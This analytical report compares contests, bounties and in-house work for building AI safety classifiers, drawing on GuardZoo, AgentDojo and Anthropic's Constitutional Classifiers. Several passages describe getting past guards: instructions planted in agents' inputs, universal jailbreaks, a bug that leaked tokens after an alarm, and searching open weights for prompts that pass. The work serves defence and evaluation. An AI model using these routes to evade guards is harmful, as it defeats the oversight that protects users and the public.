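Even text about child abuse is scarce in public data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines nine public datasets into GuardZoo, a test of guard models with 32,460 conversations and 15 categories of harm. Of the 10,647 conversations that contain exactly one kind of harm, 70 concern child abuse and 2,259 concern hate speech and harassment. A guard model that missed all 70 would lose less than one percentage point of recall across the 10,647. If a sponsor set aside a fifth of the data for testing, about 14 of the 70 would be in the test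 set.

Contests for weapons classifiers have a different problem, because a sponsor can't publish good examples of harmful answers without publishing the instructions it wants to suppress. Bounties work better here, since participants only have to supply attacks and the company can keep its reference answers private. That may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI offer bounties for attacks on their safeguards against biological threats. But the company's own staff still have to build the classifier.

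### Labels that people dispute

Mo and colleagues labeled GuardZoo by first having three commercial language models classify each conversation as safe or unsafe and name the kinds of harm in the unsafe ones. The three models gave identical answers for 20,133 conversations and disagreed on the other 12,327, or 38%, sometimes only about the category. Professional annotators settled the disputed cases. If a contest used these labels, entrants would do best on the disputed cases by predicting what those annotators thought. On the other 62%, any mistake that all three models made would be scored as the right answer.

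Mo and colleagues also trained guard models on this data, some to recognise every category and others to specialise in one group of harms. The table compares a general model with 8 billion parameters to specialised ones with 0.6 billion, using F1 averaged over the categories in each group.

| Group of harms | Large general model | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that break rules or follow planted instructions | 0.831 | 0.944 |
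| Cyberattacks, copyright and confidential information | 0.814 | 0.837 |
| Physical harm, self-harm and abuse | 0.783 | 0.786 |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Hate speech, politics, misinformation and sexual content | 0.742 | 0.707 |

The last group, which contains most of the contested speech, has the lowest scores, and specialising didn't raise them. A specialised model with 8 billion parameters reached only 0.718. Disputed labels are a likely reason, since a classifier can't reliably match labels that are partly arbitrary. For agents, a model less than a tenth of the size did much better when that was its only task. Part of this gain may be illusory, because the scores appear to cover only harmful conversations. They therefore measure whether a model names the right kind of harm, which it might do partly by recognising the format of an agent's log.

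### Agent tasks that are expensive to check

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, measured how well Meta's guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B protects agents that use tools such as email. The model flagged 85% of the harmful tool calls in a curated set, such as sending personal data to unapproved recipients, but only 54% of the instructions that attackers in another test, AgentDojo, try to plant in material an agent reads. The false positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. The gap in detection is probably real, but its size is uncertain because both samples are small. The curated set has only 60 tool calls, including harmless ones, and there are only 35 planted instructions, so the true detection rate for planted instructions could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

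Many planted instructions look harmless on their own. A request to forward a file is fine when it comes from the user but may be an attack when it comes from a web page the agent has opened. Ray tested whether models can tell such cases apart, using 123 pairs of agent actions that were identical except for the source of the instruction. A general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. So a fairly small model can make the distinction, but only if it sees where an instruction came from. When a contest provides only isolated pieces of text, entrants can't build this ability and have no reason to try.

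Agent tasks are also harder to label than conversations. AgentDojo checks automatically whether an attack succeeded by the end of a task, but it doesn't identify which of the agent's actions were harmful. Ray declined to label every action in a successful attack as harmful, because many are ordinary steps, so somebody would have to read the logs to find the harmful ones. If three reviewers each need two minutes for a short conversation and an hour for a long agent task, labelling 1,000 conversations takes 100 hours and labelling 1,000 tasks takes 3,000. Amazon's organisers kept their tournament to English, Python and five exchanges partly for such reasons. Sahai and colleagues had programs do the attacking because human attackers are too expensive at that scale.

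A list of labelled actions would still not be enough to score classifiers properly, because a blocked agent tries something else. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks with planted attacks, and 45 attacks succeeded without a classifier. Only four succeeded when the 3-billion-parameter model blocked suspicious actions. But the model blocked 78% of the agent's attempted actions, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. On the office tasks, where no attack had ever succeeded, completion fell from 26% to 16%. In a second run of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the classifier and five only with it, because a blocked action sometimes led the agent into a different attack. A sponsor would therefore have to rerun the agent for each classifier, which comes to almost a million runs for 1,000 entries and 949 tasks.

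### Languages without a sponsor

Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, and most tests of AI systems cover only a few dominant languages, according to tech.africa's *GSMA and Zindi launch AI safety challenge to stress-test language models*. In the test in Southeast Asian languages mentioned earlier, two widely used guard models did best at a threshold far below the usual one. An operator can recover some of the lost recall by lowering the threshold, but first needs labelled messages in the language to find out where to set it.

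A company with few customers who speak a language has little reason to pay for labels in that language. Even Jigsaw's multilingual contest tested six languages that each have tens of millions of speakers. GuardZoo doesn't address this problem either, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well guards work in new languages.

### Which gaps contests make worse

Staff at Meta, Alibaba and Google built most of the guard models in these tests, so in-house development leaves coverage gaps too. As released, Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B had an F1 of 0.70 on GuardZoo, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had 0.80, and the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma had 0.55. The published figures imply that about 60% of the test conversations are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score about 0.75. Part of the shortfall arises because the companies built their models around other definitions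 of harm, but coverage gaps also arise this way.

Retraining helped only on familiar kinds of data. After Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard-8B on seven of the nine sources, its F1 was 0.91 on new conversations from those sources and 0.37 on the two sources left out. Harm is rarer in those two, which by itself lowers F1. But the published accuracy and F1 figures imply that recall also fell, from at least 91% to between 23% and 35%. Llama-Guard-3-8B, with the same training, still caught at least 62% of harmful conversations from the unfamiliar sources.

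None of these tests included a classifier built for a contest, so we have to infer the effect of contests from their incentives, which probably worsen the neglect of rare harms. A manager can assign an engineer to child safety for six months even if the average score doesn't move, while an entrant who did the same would fall behind rivals who spent the time on hate speech. A sponsor could counter this by giving every category equal weight, but with only about 14 examples of child abuse, luck would affect the ranking, as it would with very small identity groups in Jigsaw's formula.

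Contests also widen the gaps caused by secrecy, because staff can work with logs and dangerous examples that the public can't see. Neither approach has a clear advantage on contested speech, although a company can revise an unclear rule halfway through the work and a contest mostly can't. I expect contests to narrow the gap for small languages, because the knowledge a company lacks is spread among people it doesn't employ, and many of them may work for modest prizes.

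### Prizes for test sets

A sponsor can also pay outsiders to expose a gap and leave others to close it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, did this in March 2024 when it opened SafeBench, a contest for new tests of AI safety. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, funded by Schmidt Sciences. The contest drew nearly 100 submissions, according to the Center's 2025 newsletter announcing the winners, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*.

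SafeBench gave one of its $50,000 first prizes to AgentDojo, the test that later revealed Llama-Guard-3-8B's weakness against planted instructions. Another first-prize winner, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking tasks, and the US and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic have used it to evaluate models. It is hard to tell how much of this work the prizes caused, because the rules accepted any test published after the contest opened, even if its creators had already written it up. AgentDojo also appeared at NeurIPS, which is a strong incentive in itself.

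The winning entries also covered few of the neglected harms. Only AgentDojo and JailBreakV, a collection of jailbreaks with 20,000 text prompts and 8,000 images, are directly relevant to safety classifiers. Most of the others measure what AI models can do, such as breaking into websites or correcting laboratory protocols. None focuses on child abuse, contested speech or a language with few speakers. Entries were judged partly on how easily others could evaluate the results, which again disadvantages work on harms that are expensive to check. A future sponsor could reserve a prize for each neglected harm and pay part of the labelling costs in advance.

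### Contests on neglected subjects

In March 2026, GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, and Zindi, a platform for data science contests, offered $5,000 in prizes for attacks on language models in African languages. Participants made more than 42,000 attempts, of which 4,216 passed validation and became a public test set in July, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. The prize money came to about $1.20 per test, not counting what the organisers spent on validation.

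Four days after the start, meganomaly (2026) announced fixes to the scoring rule on Zindi's behalf in *Scoring Update*. Repeated attacks would no longer inflate scores, and the organisers would check more strictly whether the models' reported answers were plausible.

Participants also concentrated on the larger languages. In GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the material, Hausa for 21.6% and Yoruba for 14.1%, while Akan accounts for 3.2%, or about 135 tests. Zindi had also listed models for Lingala, Wolof, Tigrinya and Malagasy, but none of these is among the eight most common languages, which make up 95% of the material. Separate prizes for each language would probably have spread the effort more evenly. Somebody still has to run guard models on the test set to find out how well they work in any of these languages.

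Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, has tried to do the same for neglected topics. With support from Google.org, it planned ten "bias bounties", which are in effect small contests, and offered $10,000 in the first. The second, in autumn 2024, was about propaganda images from far-right groups in the Nordic region. According to Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty 2* (2024), entrants received unlabelled images and had to write a program that sorted them into two groups. The organisers then compared the groups with their own labels, treating first one group and then the other as hateful, and recorded the higher accuracy.

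Under this rule, a program could easily score well without detecting anything. If 80% of the test images were harmless, a program that put every image in one group would score 80%. A program could also score well by separating photographs from drawings if most of the propaganda happened to be drawn. Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty* lists the winners without their scores, so it doesn't show whether any entry worked.

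The same page shows how much the choice of topic depends on finding a partner. The next two sets of challenges were about where to plant trees in India and how to make video calls easier for neurodivergent people. The page gives no dates for a bounty, planned with the Indian group Tattle Civic Tech, on detecting intimate images whose meaning depends on local culture. The programme has since moved to Zindi, where a mapping contest gives every entry a scorecard of its coverage gaps beside its leaderboard score. If sponsors of classifier contests adopted such scorecards, entrants would see whom their systems fail, but they would have little reason to fix those failures unless the scorecard affected the prizes.

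### Sealed tests

For the extremist images, Humane Intelligence required participants to be adults, sign a waiver and keep the images off GitHub. Everyone who took part still had a copy, so this approach suits offensive material that people may lawfully hold, but it would not work for child abuse images or weapons instructions.

In a sealed test, entrants submit their programs and never see the data, as in the SAFE contest for detecting synthetic video. An organisation that is legally allowed to hold child abuse images could run such a test on its own isolated computers and publish only the scores.

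Entrants would struggle to get training data. In the SAFE contest they could generate as many synthetic videos as they liked, but nobody can do that with child abuse material. Entrants could instead combine a detector of nudity with a detector of apparent age, each trained on lawful images, and the sealed test would show how well the combination works. For weapons knowledge, staff who write realistic dangerous examples for a sealed test could also train their own classifier on them, which would put outsiders at a disadvantage. The test would therefore probably be more useful for auditing companies' classifiers than for getting new ones from the public.

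### Unpaid open work

Some classifiers get built without prizes. In December 2025, ROOST, a nonprofit that develops free online safety tools, held a one-day hackathon in San Francisco with OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* (2025) reports that 75 people took part and that OpenAI gave selected participants up to $50,000 in credits for its models. Participants worked with gpt-oss-safeguard, a free OpenAI model that classifies content according to a policy the user writes. Some compared wordings of a policy, and others tried to jailbreak the model.

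Such a model partly gets around two of the four conditions. A community that disagrees with others about offensive speech can write its own rule, so everyone doesn't have to agree on one set of labels. It also doesn't need a sponsor to pay for training. ROOST published no measurements from the day, so it is unclear whether the projects worked.

Unpaid work also tends to go where demand is already high. The most popular safety model that ROOST mentions, a detector of sexual images, had 90.5 million downloads a month, while gpt-oss-safeguard, then less than two months old, had just over 40,000. A small Wolof-language forum could write its rules for gpt-oss-safeguard in an afternoon, but it would still need a few hundred labelled posts to test whether the model follows them in Wolof.

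## In-house development compared, step by step

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of how its staff built Constitutional Classifiers, the guard models that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. We can use them to follow one in-house classifier from its written rules to its upkeep and compare each step with an open contest. Nearly all the performance figures come from Anthropic itself.

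### Rules that can change midway

The work starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. The example in *Constitutional Classifiers* allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or producing them in larger quantities. The list of permitted topics is meant to limit refusals of harmless requests.

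The first version of Anthropic's classifier refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so the staff greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, generated more varied training data and reset the thresholds. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

A contest sponsor has much less freedom to change its classification rules, because they are built into the labels. If it finds in the third month that the labels treat ordinary chemistry homework as harmful, it has to relabel the training data and the hidden test, and entrants lose part of their work. A sponsor can avoid some of this by including the rule in each test item, as Jigsaw did in 2025. Entrants then build classifiers that take the rule as input, and the sponsor can reword a rule later without starting again.

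### Training data that outsiders cannot have

Anthropic generates most of its training data with a version of Claude that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. This model writes requests on every topic in the constitution and then answers them, and another model removes any refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the results, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks and combines these changes. A language model also invents new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. In Anthropic's tests, recall at a fixed false positive rate rose with the amount of data and generally with the number of ways of disguising a request.

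A contest sponsor can't hand out dangerous answers like these. It could more safely give entrants only the requests, which would be enough to train an input guard but not an output guard.

Real traffic has given in-house developers less of an advantage in training than one might expect. Anthropic collected its harmless examples from contractors instead of using customers' conversations. It used real conversations to measure refusals, first with a random sample of 5,000 and later by running the new system alongside Claude for a month without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve future versions. A contest sponsor could also use private conversations in a sealed test but could not let entrants train on them.

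### Fitting the classifier to the model

The 2025 system used two language models retrained as guards, one to check requests and one to check answers. The answer guard updated its score after every token (a word or part of a word), and the system cut the answer off once the score passed a threshold. Together the guards added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude.

To reduce this computation, the staff used activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads and writes. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a risk score. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

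Training a probe to work while an answer is still in progress is hard because each label describes a whole exchange. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns to weapons, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Anthropic instead weights each position in the text by the exponential of the probe's raw score there. Positions with low scores then count for almost nothing, while a high score in a harmless exchange adds a large penalty. Training also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a refusal.

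An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that probes detected harmful requests about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. The researchers withheld the true costs "for commercial reasons" and gave illustrative ones. They also did not test the probes against attackers trying to defeat them, though Anthropic later did this with the complete system. Their performance measure would suit a contest because it gives low false positive rates more weight than ordinary AUC does. It computes the area under the curve only for false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

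The 2026 system uses a probe to decide which exchanges a more expensive classifier should examine. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

Before probes were added, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the second classifier. A probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to about 0.055. This accounts for the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

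Contest entrants could build such a probe only if they had the protected model's activations. A company that keeps its model secret will not share these, but a sponsor that wants to protect a freely downloadable model could run a contest for probes. The winning probe would work only with that model, so someone would have to train a new probe for the next model.

Company staff usually try fewer approaches than a crowd would, and Anthropic's results show that variety is valuable. Averaging the scores of two retrained language models reduced successful attacks only modestly, because the two made similar mistakes. Averaging a language model with a probe reduced them much more. A contest may produce kinds of detector that the staff would not have thought of, but a sponsor can't count on this, because the winning entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge were too similar to one another.

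### Grading one's own work

In Anthropic's automated test of the 2025 system, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Anthropic's staff assembled the attacks, built the automatic grader and chose the thresholds, though the attacks included disguises absent from the training data. The classifiers added about 19 refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. The added refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, a difference that an average over all traffic hides.

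For the 2026 paper, Anthropic compared a rebuilt version of the old system with three newer ones. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost, old system = 100 | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
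| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic puts the final system's total compute overhead at about 1% when it protects Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system. The 2025 system protected a different model, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

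How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. In its announcement, Anthropic claims an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt old system, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, the drop is 32%. The final system also refuses more than either of the two versions before it. None of these figures is false, but a company that chooses its own baseline can choose one that makes the improvement look larger.

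The evidence on weaknesses is also more limited than the rates suggest. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the reward structure between some of the tests. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

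Outsiders do some of the checking. The British and American governments' AI institutes and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked various versions of the system. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, though reviewers could not rerun the tests because the system is secret. In a contest, the organisers score every entry on the same hidden data and publish the losing scores too. An in-house team that tries twenty designs can choose to publish only the best result, which partly reflects luck.

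In-house testing can, however, cover the whole system. In the 2024 bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output guard had raised an alarm. A contest that tests a classifier in isolation would not reveal such an error. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader instead of the classifiers, for example by eliciting very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. Metric gaming therefore also affects in-house development when the company pays people according to a score.

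### The Netflix Prize

The best-known contest winner that its sponsor never used comes from outside AI safety. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in how accurately its software predicted customers' film ratings. Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, a 2013 account from inside the company, describes a winning entry that blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work needed to run them. By then the company was also moving into streaming, where predicting star ratings mattered less than choosing which titles to show.

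But Netflix did use an earlier result of the same contest. After one year, it gave a smaller prize to a team that had worked more than 2,000 hours and improved accuracy by 8.43% by combining 107 algorithms. Netflix took only the two best algorithms. A simple blend of the two had an error of 0.88, compared with 0.8914 for the better one alone. Netflix's engineers still had to make them handle more than 5 billion ratings, instead of the contest's 100 million, and update as customers added new ones. Both algorithms were still in use in 2013.

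The contest therefore gave Netflix two useful methods, which its own staff turned into a working system. The last few points of improvement took years, perhaps partly because people rate inconsistently. This inconsistency limits accuracy, much as disagreement among raters did in Jigsaw's severity contest. Amatriain notes that the prize threshold was fairly close to that limit.

### Running and maintaining a winning classifier

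A contest can allow entries far more computing than a platform could afford. The Deepfake Detection Challenge allowed 90 hours for 10,000 ten-second clips, or about 32 seconds of processing per clip. At that rate, a platform that received a million such clips a day would need 375 graphics processors running around the clock. It could instead run the winning ensemble once on a large collection of clips and train a smaller model to reproduce its scores. Anthropic trained its probe this way, on the scores of a larger classifier.

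The sponsor also needs the legal right to do this. Amazon's tournament rules gave it a permanent licence and access to source code, while the organisers of the SAFE video contest received no code. A sponsor that waits until after the contest to ask for the training code has little to bargain with. The winning model may also depend on other people's models or data, which come with their own licences.

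Several deepfake contests have moved at least partway towards practical use. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that Facebook intended to use the findings of its challenge to improve its existing detector. Seferbekov's winning model also became part of FakeFinder, a detection platform that Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz present on the website of IQT, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The code for the model last changed in January 2022, and the owner archived the project a year later, so that version has not been trained on output from video generators that appeared after the last change.

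BitMind is a clearer case of lasting use. Unlike an archived project, it has employees who update the winning detectors and a stream of new fakes to train them on. Miyachi and Uys found that this upkeep helped.

Singapore's Trusted Media Challenge, a fake-media detection contest that began in 2021, tried to pay for this later work. SMU, a university whose researchers took part, reports that the top three teams were to receive prizes and start-up grants worth S$700,000. According to AI Singapore, which ran the contest, the winner was working towards adding his model to BytePlus, a business service of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and another team planned to develop its model through a start-up. A start-up grant gives a team money to continue but doesn't oblige it to maintain the classifier for the sponsor.

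Anthropic's staff already have the whole process for making a classifier. To cover a new threat, they can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. A contest sponsor that buys only a finished model has to reconstruct that process before it can repair the model.

### The dispute over published classifiers

Once a classifier's code and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, attackers can test it on their own computers as often as they like, and nobody will notice or suspend their accounts. Contests often require publication, but companies also publish classifiers their own staff built. For example, OpenAI published two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

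OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the gpt-oss-safeguard models as an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that also works from a written policy. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts. Reasoning about a policy afresh for each item takes a lot of computing, and safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the open models.

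OpenAI kept its stronger tool, Safety Reasoner, for internal use. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on a test that requires labeling each item correctly under several policies at once, compared with 46.3% and 43.6% for the published models. These scores look low partly because a single wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. With five policies and independent errors, they would correspond to about 88%, 86% and 85% accuracy per policy. All three models had an F1 of about 0.83 on a public moderation test, so that test alone would not have revealed the difference.

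Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, reports two objections to the release. David Krueger of Mila, a Canadian AI institute, warned that open classifiers help attackers as well as defenders, because they make it easier to develop ways around them and similar safeguards. An attacker who has the weights can use software to search hundreds of thousands of prompts for one that the classifier passes. Some prompts found this way also work on models whose weights are secret. John Thickstun of Cornell University worried that industry might adopt OpenAI's view of what is safe and stop investigating what different parts of society need.

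Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute replied that sharing defences may cause short-term harm but leads to more robust ones in the long run. He also considered the tools useful for small companies that could not train their own. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway. His group had accidentally found a method that got past the safeguards of all major developers about 95% of the time. But he thought open classifiers were still worth having against less determined people.

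Krueger's objection is strongest for classifiers that guard against weapons, where one determined attacker can do great damage. A games forum that filters insults loses much less if someone gets around its filter, and Trager's reply fits that case well. Thickstun's concern is weaker here than for a classifier with fixed rules, since users write their own policies. However, OpenAI's experts still shaped how the model interprets those policies.

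Mavroudis's argument depends on someone fixing the weaknesses that outsiders find. *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, an announcement of the release, calls the model a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back." Small platforms therefore won't lose it if OpenAI changes its mind, but flawed copies will also stay in circulation. ROOST, which supports the model's users, has $27 million and backing from OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. A contest winner's code usually has no such organisation behind it, so publishing it exposes its weaknesses with no assurance that anyone will fix them.

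### The full cost of each route

The Deepfake Detection Challenge paid $1 million in prizes, but Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, put the company's contribution at roughly $10 million, VentureBeat reports. Amazon's cloud division gave another $1 million in computing credits, so prizes were less than a tenth of the total. The organisers had to recruit more than 3,500 actors and produce 38 days of video before anyone could compete.

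Those figures leave out the entrants' time. If each of the 2,114 entrants worked 40 hours, they contributed about 85,000 hours, worth $4.2 million at $50 an hour. The sponsor didn't pay for most of that time, but it is part of the classifier's cost to society.

In-house costs are harder to see because companies seldom publish them. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the 2024 bounty, but salaries are likely to be a much larger expense. The paper on the 2026 system has 29 authors, all Anthropic staff. If they spent an average of three months each on the system, and each cost the company $400,000 a year, their time would have cost $2.9 million. The total would also include computing and the work of people not listed as authors.

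An in-house team and a contest both need labelled data and a trustworthy test, so a sponsor should leave those costs out of the comparison. A contest replaces the cost of building the model with the costs of prizes, support for entrants and adapting the winner. Suppose five engineers at $400,000 a year could build a comparable detector in six months. They would cost $1 million, the same as the prizes in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, and would still be available to maintain the detector.

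For a large service, running costs can exceed all of this. If a company spends $100 million a year running its model, a guard that adds 23.7% costs $23.7 million a year, and one that adds 1% costs $1 million. Anthropic's staff had a strong reason to look for a cheaper design because the company pays the running costs. Contest entrants have the same reason only if the scoring rule lowers their score for using more computing.

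To compare the quality of the two approaches fairly, a sponsor would have to give entrants and its own staff the same task, hidden test and budget. Meta's entry in its own challenge could have provided part of this comparison, but it was never ranked. Another sponsor could repeat the attempt at little extra cost, as long as the staff who compete never see the test labels. It would have to record the staff's hours and computing use, retest both classifiers on new material a year later, and include any retraining in each side's costs.
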